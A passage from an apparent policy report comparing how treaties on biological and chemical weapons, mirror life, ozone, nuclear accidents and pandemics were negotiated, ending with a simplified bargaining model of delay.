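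An accident almost exposed the programme in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Meselson found that explanation plausible when he looked into the case in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union broke up he was able to work in the city, and in 1994 his team showed that the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory. Even a leading expert who wanted the treaty to succeed could not judge the evidence properly without access to the site.

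Defectors revealed the programme, beginning in 1989. Wasil and colleagues conclude that relying on members to report on themselves undermined the convention. Trager thinks the convention has still done some good, noting that only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons and that scientists could not admit to working on them. He accepts that nobody can be certain what countries would have built without it.

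### How the inspection protocol collapsed

In 1991, the members of the convention asked government experts to study how inspections might work. The experts assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite images to visits and sampling, and reported in 1993 that some combination of them could be useful. Formal talks on a protocol opened in January 1995.

By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits to them, and it would have let an international body investigate suspected violations. In July the United States rejected the draft, saying that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would put military and business secrets at risk. Drug companies had lobbied against intrusive visits because a sample of a microbe could reveal years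 of research. Other governments also had objections, especially to Western export controls, but it was the American decision that ended the talks.

The exposure of the Soviet programme led governments to open talks but, unlike the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear work, did not lead to stricter inspections. A shock may therefore be enough to start negotiations but not to finish them.

In December 2022, after about 20 years of stalemate, the 184 members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to set up another expert group, according to *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention* in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung. The group was to consider several subjects, including verification, and finish by the next review conference, five years later. Even a successful report would only return the members to roughly where they were in 1993, before they began negotiating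 a protocol.

### Ninety years of chemical weapons bans

States began to ban chemical weapons before anyone had used them on a modern battlefield. At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, which arguably complied with the wording because the promise covered only projectiles. Both sides soon used gas in shells as well.

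The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and bacteria in war. It did not stop states from making or storing these weapons, and many reserved the right to use them if an enemy used them first. The main armies of the Second World War held large stocks of gas but did not use it against one another in Europe, probably because each expected retaliation.

The disarmament conference in Geneva set up a working group on a full chemical weapons ban in March 1980, and the talks then took twelve and a half years. Verification was the main difficulty. In 1984 the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere in a member's territory at short notice. Many diplomats assumed the Soviet Union would refuse, but it accepted the principle in 1987, and American officials then had to consider what foreign inspectors might see in the United States. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops and Kurdish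 civilians in the 1980s made a ban more urgent, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the distrust.

### How the chemical industry helped

From 1988, more than a dozen countries held trial inspections, many of them at working chemical plants. A team acting as inspectors compared a factory's records with its equipment and stocks, and sometimes took samples. The company noted which of its secrets the visitors could have learned. Negotiators learned from these trials how long a visit should last and which documents inspectors needed. The trials also supported the idea of managed access, which lets a site cover unrelated equipment or put away papers if it settles the inspectors' concern another way.

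Chemical companies had several reasons to help. They made little or no money from poison gas. Their reputation was bad after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and after reports that Western firms had supplied Iraq. Managed access reduced the risk to their secrets. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so a company could lose customers if its government did not join. American chemical manufacturers lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997.

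Biotechnology firms stood to benefit less from a biological protocol, and they thought it put them at greater risk. Inspectors at a chemical plant can look for large quantities of a few known compounds, but a dangerous microbe can be grown from a tiny sample. A firm's own strain may also be its most valuable secret.

### What chemical inspectors check

Negotiators settled the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and 130 states signed it in January 1993. It entered into force in April 1997, and its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), began work that year. Wasil and colleagues note that negotiators modelled the OPCW on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

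The convention divides the most closely monitored chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use, and members may keep only small amounts for purposes such as research and protection. Schedule 2 consists mainly of ingredients for chemical weapons that also have limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is also used to make plastics. Companies must report production above certain amounts, and inspectors visit some of the plants.

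At a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals, inspectors check whether the amounts add up. Suppose a factory bought 100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas. If 10 tonnes are in storage and the ink it sold accounts for 88, the inspectors need an explanation for the remaining 2 tonnes, which could make about 2 tonnes of mustard gas. Inspectors can also test samples for banned chemicals. Software can limit the results to compounds on an agreed list, so the test does not reveal the company's other products.

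Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. Perhaps governments prefer to settle their doubts privately, or fear political damage if inspectors cannot confirm their accusation.

Inspectors also watched members destroy their weapons. The convention's original deadline was 2007, but the United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, did not finish until July 2023. By then, members had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes.

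The inspectorate has not stopped every attack. Syria used chemical weapons again after joining the convention in 2013, and the other members later suspended some of its rights. The UK Government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called Russia the gravest threat to the convention, accused Russian forces of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, and urged the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia has denied breaking the treaty. The convention has worked better against declared stockpiles, which are easier to verify than a few grams of nerve agent in a secret laboratory.

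### The warning about mirror life

Scientists are now trying to stop one biological danger, mirror bacteria, before anyone can create it. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth mostly uses only one of them. Chemists have made mirror-image versions of biological molecules for decades, and some have become medicines because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of such molecules, and nobody has built one.

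*Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), given at a workshop, cites a 1992 letter in *Science* which said mirror life would have a built-in immunity to attack from normal life. The letter urged anyone who wanted to create it to think this through first. Little followed until 2024, when a working group of 38 scientists and policy specialists, including researchers in China, India, Brazil and Japan, examined the risk in detail. Some members of the group had hoped to make mirror organisms themselves.

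On 12 December 2024, the group published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), they asked funders not to support the creation of mirror life and asked scientists to pause. Common Dreams quotes their conclusion that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

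They argue that immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either, and most antibiotics would probably fail. Most nutrients would have the wrong shape for it, so it would have trouble finding food. But it could eat nutrients that have no left or right form, and Smith adds that engineers could equip it to eat some of the others.

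Much of the argument about mirror life's dangers is extrapolation. In a 2026 Straits Times commentary, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, scientists at the National University of Singapore acknowledge that nobody can confirm some of the risks without creating the organism. NIH could relax its rules on recombinant DNA as experiments proved safe, but a decisive test of mirror life might cause the disaster researchers fear. Researchers can still test part of the argument safely by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules.

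The working group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and Smith gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Since then, chemists have become better at making large mirror proteins. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell that could grow and divide for a few generations, though they used ordinary molecules rather than mirror ones.

### What has happened since the warning

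Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Scientists discussed mirror life at a meeting in California in February 2025, then in Paris, Manchester and Washington, and in Singapore in September 2026. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund supported many of these discussions, asked the US National Academies to hold the Washington workshop, and helped organise the Singapore meeting. The number of meetings is therefore a poor measure of how many experts have independently reached the same view.

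Public bodies have mostly issued statements about mirror life. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposes a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reported a joint statement by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association that mirror organisms should never be created. Much like the early Pugwash discussions, that statement came from experts in rival states while no formal talks were under way.

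The United States went further in July 2026, nineteen months after the warning. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. This includes creating mirror organisms, according to a footnote. Scientists whose work may fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

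Like the 1976 guidelines, the policy works mainly through public funding. It encourages institutions without federal funds to adopt similar oversight, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. It also leaves most purely computational work alone. The policy mentions mirror life only in a footnote, which was easy to miss. Three days after NIH announced the policy's release, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) stated that governments had not yet set out policy responses to mirror life.

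The scientists have not agreed where a ban should begin. One possible starting point is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes proteins in a cell. It could make mirror drugs cheaper, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium. Before the Singapore meeting, *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, a page by Founders Pledge, which funds the Dialogues Fund, described the meeting as a chance to build consensus for prohibiting the mirror ribosome. Afterwards, the Singapore scientists wrote that researchers still disagreed about how early in the research a ban should apply. They suggested increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to a living cell.

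Funders gave up little when they refused to support mirror bacteria, which have no obvious use. A ban on mirror ribosomes would deprive researchers and drug companies of a useful tool, so it would be a better test of how much influence the experts have.

### Speed and strength compared

Among the finished cases, the agreement with the strongest controls took longest to negotiate. The chemical ban, which had many inspectors, took more than twelve years, compared with about two for the biological ban, which had none. But three cases are too few to establish a rule. If Trager is right, the military value of chemical weapons made inspection more necessary and bargaining harder, so inspection may account for only part of the delay.

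Governments in a hurry could sign a simple ban first and add inspectors later. This worked for nuclear plants, but in more than fifty years it has not worked for biological weapons. The negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty had an advantage over those who drafted the biological protocol, because they had tested inspections at real factories and chemical companies wanted the treaty to succeed.

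Mirror life leaves less room for gradual improvement. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that the usual approach of watching a technology and then managing its harms does not apply, because containment may be impossible once a viable organism exists. RAND's researchers want the United States to involve its competitors, and a summary of their strategy, Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, singles out China. A ban that covered only allies would leave other capable laboratories free to continue.

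| Event | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | September 1973 | 1925 | 1899 | 1992 |
| Expert community | 1974 | 1959 | 1959 | 2024 |
| Formal talks open | None between governments | July 1969 | March 1980 | None |
| Agreed text | June 1976, US guidelines | September 1971 | September 1992 | None |
| Entry into force | 1976, for NIH-funded work | March 1975 | April 1997 | None |
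| Working verification | 1976, local committees | None | 1997 | None |

The dates for the two weapons treaties are the least certain of those at the top of the table. The table uses the dates of the earliest bans, at The Hague and Geneva, for the first warnings, because someone must have raised the danger by then. It dates the expert community from a Pugwash conference on biological and chemical weapons in August 1959. By these dates, the biological ban took 46 years from warning to text, although the talks were short, and the chemical ban took 93. Mirror life has gone without an agreement for 34 years, counting from the 1992 letter, or for less than two, counting from the detailed warning of December 2024.

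## What sped up or slowed agreements on ozone, nuclear accidents and pandemics

The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons required governments to give up things that some of them wanted. Hardly anyone wants a thinner ozone layer, a reactor accident or a pandemic, so the disputes in these fields were mostly about who would pay for prevention and who would have to share information. Each field also had a sudden event that frightened people before the main agreement, so these cases are useful for judging whether a shock speeds up agreement.

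### The warning about ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock, using an instrument he had invented, found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. He assumed they did no harm. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs would destroy ozone.

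The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

1. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
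2. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine goes free (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

The chlorine atom comes out of these reactions unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, so the damage continues long after factories stop making them.

### Early limits and a treaty without any

The first controls came quickly. In 1975 Oregon banned CFCs in spray cans, and Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them. By October 1978 the United States had banned them in most sprays. The economist Eugenie Dugoua points out in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023) that these steps cost little because pump sprays and other simple replacements already existed.

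Refrigerators and air conditioners had no such replacement. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, helped organise an industry alliance against them. The threat then began to seem smaller. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent, but its 1982 and 1983 reports suggested 2 to 4 per cent. The Reagan administration disliked new regulation anyway, and public interest had faded once CFCs were out of spray cans.

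The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) kept governments engaged on ozone by setting up a committee in 1977 to coordinate research and opening treaty talks in January 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on CFCs in sprays, which several of them already had. The European Community wanted a limit on production capacity, of which its factories had plenty to spare. Each side was proposing a policy that would require it to change almost nothing.

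Negotiators settled in March 1985 on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed its parties to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Spector and Korula (1992), in *The Post-Agreement Negotiation Process*, write that environmental diplomacy commonly starts with a broad convention and adds detailed protocols later. They attribute this to scientific uncertainty and the difficulty of finding terms that all countries consider fair.

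### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Two months later, in May 1985, the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Models had predicted a slow, worldwide decline, and nobody had expected such a large or sudden loss. Scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or natural changes in the atmosphere had caused it.

Talks on a protocol opened in December 1986 and produced a text in nine months. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before they had proof of what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Aircraft measurements made that season linked the ozone loss to chlorine, but the results came out just after the signing.

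The negotiators started with modest targets and made them easy to tighten. Parties would freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and halve it by 1998, while poorer countries had ten extra years. From 1990 the parties would review the limits at least every four years, with advice from expert panels. If they could not agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority that also accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. That decision would bind every party without each having to ratify it. Adding a new chemical still required a ratified amendment.

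The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from those countries, and later products that contained CFCs. They would also consider banning products made with CFCs but not containing them. A country that stayed out to sell cheap refrigerators would lose many customers, and a company could not escape the limits by moving its factory to such a country.

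China and India joined only after the parties agreed in London in 1990 to pay for poorer countries' changeover. At the same meeting, the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. Dugoua calculates that production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

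| Event | Ozone |
|---|---|
| First warning | June 1974, Molina and Rowland's paper |
| Expert community | 1977, UNEP's research committee |
| Formal talks open | January 1982 |
| Agreed text | March 1985 without limits, September 1987 with them |
| Entry into force | September 1988 and January 1989 |
| Working verification | From 1989, national reports that scientists could compare with air samples |

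By this count, the first binding international limits took just over 13 years from the warning to the treaty text. Verification was unusually easy because CFCs from any factory spread through the whole atmosphere, so scientists could check emissions with air samples, without entering a factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China.

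### Scientists or DuPont

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits the agreement to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and officials. He drew on more than 35 interviews and on files from UNEP and the US State Department. In his account, the experts influenced when the limits came and how strict they were, mainly by changing the policies of the United States and DuPont, which then changed everyone else's options.

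Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute DuPont's change of policy to profit. After the American ban on CFC sprays, the industry had too many factories, and CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. Substitutes would be hard to make and would sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would not buy them while CFCs were available, so only governments could create the market. Most buyers could afford the increase, since the chemical was a small part of the price of a product such as a refrigerator.

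A stronger version of this explanation, also popular, is that DuPont already had the substitutes. Cass Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun to switch to safe alternatives. Dugoua tested this idea by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 molecules experts had named as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared these with industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone.

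The number of patents on the substitutes was low and flat until 1987. It then rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, or about 135 per cent by a second, more cautious method. Filings grew gradually, which suggests that companies did most of the work after governments signed the treaty. If they had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty was certain, they should have filed a burst of patents as soon as it was signed.

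Dugoua's evidence against a secret breakthrough is strong, but it is less decisive about how much of the research the treaty caused. Proof that CFCs had made the ozone hole and DuPont's decision to stop selling them both came within six months of the signing, and either could have prompted chemists to start work. Dugoua did check whether consumer pressure explained the increase, and found a similar rise for molecules that had no use in consumer products.

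The earlier history of substitutes fits her findings. DuPont had identified several by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive, and it stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. Smith (1998) reports in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* that CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, so their expiry cannot explain a change of policy forty years later.

DuPont changed its policy in the summer of 1986. In June Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, two scientists at the company, began reviewing the evidence. Using models like those in a recent international assessment, they found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Management accepted their advice to limit production to existing levels, and in September DuPont publicly supported an international limit. The American government set out its own negotiating principles in November.

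This order supports Haas, since the company's scientists reported before the company moved. But Steed also believed that strict American regulation was coming unless the industry acted. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had sued the EPA for failing to follow up its 1980 finding that CFCs were dangerous, and won a settlement that required the agency to decide on new limits. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the administration knew American companies would be at a disadvantage if they alone had to stop using CFCs. DuPont received scientific advice and a commercial reason to support a treaty in the same few months, so we cannot tell from the dates which mattered more.

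Britain is a better test of whether expert knowledge is enough, because its scientists had discovered the ozone hole. Its government still resisted strict limits throughout the talks, as did the country's main CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. Haas notes that the small committee that drafted the European Community's positions could support stricter controls once Britain was no longer on it. Margaret Thatcher's government became a leading supporter of a phase-out only in 1988, after scientists had firmly linked CFCs to the hole.

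Haas's boundaries for the community are also a problem. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members in his account, including Molina and Rowland, but also Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and his superior, John Negroponte. If the officials who made American policy count as members, the claim that the community influenced that policy is partly true by definition.

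Nobody would have limited CFCs if scientists had not given them reason to think the chemicals were dangerous. But DuPont's commercial interests better explain why it stopped opposing limits and why it wanted a slow timetable. It preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. DuPont did not get all it had hoped for, because electronics firms, its most profitable remaining customers, switched to cleaning with water or to processes that needed no cleaning, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs.

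### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About 140,000 people left the area, but the plant released very little radiation and none of it harmed another country. No treaty followed, but American regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. The IAEA began sending teams to review reactor safety at governments' request.

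A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. The delay broke no treaty, because no global agreement required a state to warn its neighbours.

Government experts met at the IAEA in Vienna for four weeks that summer and drafted two conventions. One requires states to report an accident that could spread radiation across a border, and the other sets out how states can request and provide help. Governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The reporting convention took effect a month later, because it needed the consent of only three states.

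The drafters built on voluntary guidelines that IAEA expert groups had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The Soviet Union was already a member of the agency, so there was already a forum that both Moscow and the West accepted. The conventions also placed few demands on governments, which must report a serious accident but don't have to change how they build or run their reactors.

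Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety itself, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until June 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl. It has countries review one another's reports but sets no detailed technical standards. The same agency had produced a treaty within five months of the accident, when the obligations were lighter.

The accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. The IAEA's members responded by adopting a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required governments to improve older reactors, but in 2015 the parties adopted a political declaration instead. Most of the radiation that left Japan went out over the Pacific, so other countries suffered little direct harm. International law also already required governments to report accidents,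 so a new treaty had less to add.

### Covid-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) had binding rules on outbreaks before Covid-19. Its members had strengthened the International Health Regulations in 2005, after the respiratory disease SARS spread to more than two dozen countries. The rules required governments to report dangerous outbreaks but did little to determine who would get vaccines.

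In December 2021, almost two years into the Covid-19 pandemic, WHO's members agreed to negotiate a new treaty. They missed their deadline of May 2024. The United States left the talks in January 2025, and the WHO assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, three years and five months after the decision to negotiate.

The members finished the text in time for that assembly by leaving out the most disputed part, an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous microbes and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produce, donating at least half of that. States cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, according to a WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*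 (2026). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

The dispute is older than Covid-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because companies could use them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Countries did not agree on a system for sharing flu viruses and the benefits from them until 2011, and it was not a treaty.

Genetic sequences make the problem harder, because a company can design a vaccine from a computer file without a sample. If anyone can download the file anonymously, nobody can prove who used it or ask for a share of the product. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want anonymous access, and poorer ones fear they would hand over their data with no guarantee of vaccines. Scientists also have a reason to prefer open databases,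 since registration and contracts could slow research in an emergency.

By July 2026 there were two competing proposals. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes a "federated" model from the African countries and a "hybrid" one from the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories and legally binding contracts, but they differ on where the data would be stored and when a company's obligations would begin. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms that WHO would use to bargain with each manufacturer. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that when talks resumed in September, nearly all the regional groups that spoke raised the question of contracts.

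*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates were still discussing some definitions that month, including what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Some delegates saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake.

The annex was due in May 2026, but the assembly gave negotiators another year. Their ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished text, though WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) repeated the aim of having it ready for May 2027. Three more rounds are due in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

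A smaller change, the amendments to the International Health Regulations, went faster. WHO's members adopted them in June 2024, and they took effect in September 2025. They needed no ratification, because such amendments bind every member that does not object in time.

### Five conditions for a warning shot

In writing about AI, a warning shot is an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger widely believed. One comparison for readers in AI governance examines Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19, with brief remarks on Fukushima and other events. It concludes that a warning shot is more likely to produce an international agreement under five conditions:

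1. An institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together already exists.
2. The cause of the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. Governments' political incentives line up.
5. A technical or policy solution is ready.

The histories above suggest roughly these answers:

| | Three Mile Island | Ozone hole | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
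| **Institution** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Clear cause** | Yes | Only after the treaty | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| **Cross-border harm** | No | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |
| **Aligned incentives** | No | Mostly, by 1987 | Yes, on reporting | No | Partly |
| **Ready solution** | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| **New global treaty** | None | After 2 years 4 months | After 5 months | None | Text after 5 years 3 months, not in force |

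All five events had a relevant institution, so they cannot show whether one is necessary. According to the comparison, a treaty on reporting accidents would have taken years without the IAEA. That is plausible, since another forum would have been hard to find during the Cold War, but there is no similar accident without an agency for comparison. Agreement did not require a clear cause, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still debating what caused the ozone hole.

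In this small group, the events that led to treaties were the ones that involved cross-border harm. They were also the ones in which governments' incentives aligned, but citing aligned incentives is almost the same as saying that governments agree when they want to. Like Kingdon's policy windows, aligned incentives are also easy to find in hindsight.

Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and five events cover only a few of them. The cases were also not chosen at random. They are well-documented events that people in AI governance often mention, and such events are likely to be the ones with dramatic outcomes. The comparison describes its conditions as a rough map rather than a way to predict anything, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

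Some of its details are wrong. It says the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties took 20 years from a proposal in 1949 to entry into force, but the convention was only adopted in 1969 and took effect more than 30 years after the proposal. It gives 14 years from the first ozone warnings to the Montreal Protocol, but Molina and Rowland's paper came 13 years before the protocol. It says the industry held off regulation for ten years, which overlooks the American ban on sprays. It also says DuPont had already developed profitable substitutes, which Dugoua's patent counts contradict. This last error matters most because it makes the solution look readier than it was.

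### What a shock shortens

The discovery of the ozone hole could have sped up only the last two years and four months of a process that took more than 13 years. When the discovery was published in May 1985, UNEP had already spent eight years coordinating the research, and governments had just signed a convention to which they could add limits. Without that work, the hole would probably have caused just as much alarm, but diplomats would first have had to agree on who should negotiate and which chemicals to discuss.

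Counting only the five months from Chernobyl to the two nuclear accident conventions also leaves out the earlier preparation. The conventions came seven and a half years after Three Mile Island, which had made reactor accidents an international concern. Similarly, the idea of a direct line between Washington and Moscow predated the Cuban crisis, after which the two governments set it up.

A shock can help with preparation indirectly if it leads governments to fund work they had neglected. The Three Mile Island accident led to some of this funding for reactor safety. But experts still need time to run tests, write definitions and learn what each government will accept, and fear does little to shorten that work. DuPont and its rivals could not produce safe substitutes on demand in 1987, so negotiators set targets that the industry expected to reach and tightened them as the chemistry improved.

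Shocks can also make a negotiation harder. Covid-19 made a treaty seem urgent, but rich countries bought most of the early vaccines, which gave poorer ones good reason to insist on enforceable contracts. Delay also gives a treaty's opponents time to organise, according to earlier research reported by Spector and Korula. Negotiators began work on the pathogen annex in July 2025, more than two years after WHO declared the Covid-19 emergency over.

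## What statistics show about the length of negotiations

Rich and poor countries would both gain from a system for sharing pathogens, but they still have not agreed on its terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives a general explanation for such delays. In its mathematical model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, and then each has to deter the other from cheating. Both states prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better.

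Earlier theorists concentrated on cheating. They argued that states cooperate more easily if they care about the future, because a state that cheats now loses the later benefits of the agreement. Fearon agrees but adds that a state that cares about the future also has more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will be bound by them for a long time.

### A simplified version of the model

The calculation below simplifies Fearon's model by assuming that the two states are in the same position, except that each prefers a different deal. It uses three quantities:

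- *h* is what a state gains each year from the deal it prefers, compared with having no agreement.
- *l* is what it gains each year from the other deal.
- *r* is the discount rate, which measures how much less a state values future benefits than present ones. At 10 per cent, a benefit a year from now is worth about a tenth less than the same benefit today.

Talks end when one state gives in and accepts the worse deal, which is worth *l* a year. Until then, each state forgoes *l* a year, because it could have had at least the worse deal by giving in. If the other state gives in first, the one that waited gets the better deal, worth *h* a year, in every future year. At a discount rate of *r*, that advantage over the worse deal is worth (*h* − *l*)/*r* today.

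In the outcome Fearon studies, the cost of waiting exactly balances the chance of winning. This happens when each state gives in at a rate of *rl*/(*h* − *l*) a year. Either of the two may give in, so the talks end at twice that rate, and the average wait is one divided by the result:

expected delay = (*h* − *l*)/(2*lr*)

With *h* = 6 and *l* = 4, the model gives these figures:

| | *r* = 10% | *r* = 5% |
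|---|---|---|
| **Value of winning the better deal** | 20 | 40 |
| **Cost of waiting a year** | 4 | 4 |
| **Rate at which each state gives in** | 20% a year | 10% a year |
| **Expected delay** | 2.5 years | 5 years |

The same change in the discount rate makes cheating less attractive. Suppose a state with the worse deal could gain 10 a year by cheating, until the other side found out and the agreement collapsed for good. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, cheating would leave it better off if the cheating stayed hidden for more than about five years. At 5 per cent, it would have to stay hidden for about ten. So the more patient states would find the agreement easier to enforce but take twice as long to reach it.

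The expected delay is an average, and individual negotiations would vary widely around it. At 10 per cent, half would end within about 1.7 years, but about one in fifty would still be going after ten years.

Delays are shorter when the two deals are more alike. In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The average delay is then one year, and the two states agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time.

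Delays can be much longer if neither state knows how badly the other needs an agreement. A state that can easily do without one holds out to prove it, and the other can find this out only by waiting. In one version of this case, Fearon finds an expected delay of about 1/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate, or roughly ten years at a rate of 10 per cent.

### How far to trust the model

Nobody can measure *h*, *l* or *r* for a real treaty, so the formula can suggest what makes talks longer but can't predict how long they will take. Fearon also assumes that only two deals are possible. When states can split the difference, some bargaining models predict immediate agreement, while others allow long delays. Even in his model, one state may give in at once. He mentions other causes of delay, including complicated subjects, scientific disagreement and the time leaders need to win support at home.

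Fearon uses the early nuclear arms race as an example of holding out. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output." He concluded that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Matthew Evangelista, however, thinks most American officials in this period preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. If he is right, the two governments had nothing to bargain over, and Fearon's model does not apply.

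Trade talks are a clearer example of how deadlines affect negotiations. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made their main concessions just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out in 1967. Earlier deadlines that the negotiators set for themselves had little effect. But in the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, negotiators missed even the deadlines set by Congress three times. Deadlines seem to help only if the parties believe that they can't reach a deal afterwards.

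### How to count talks that have not ended

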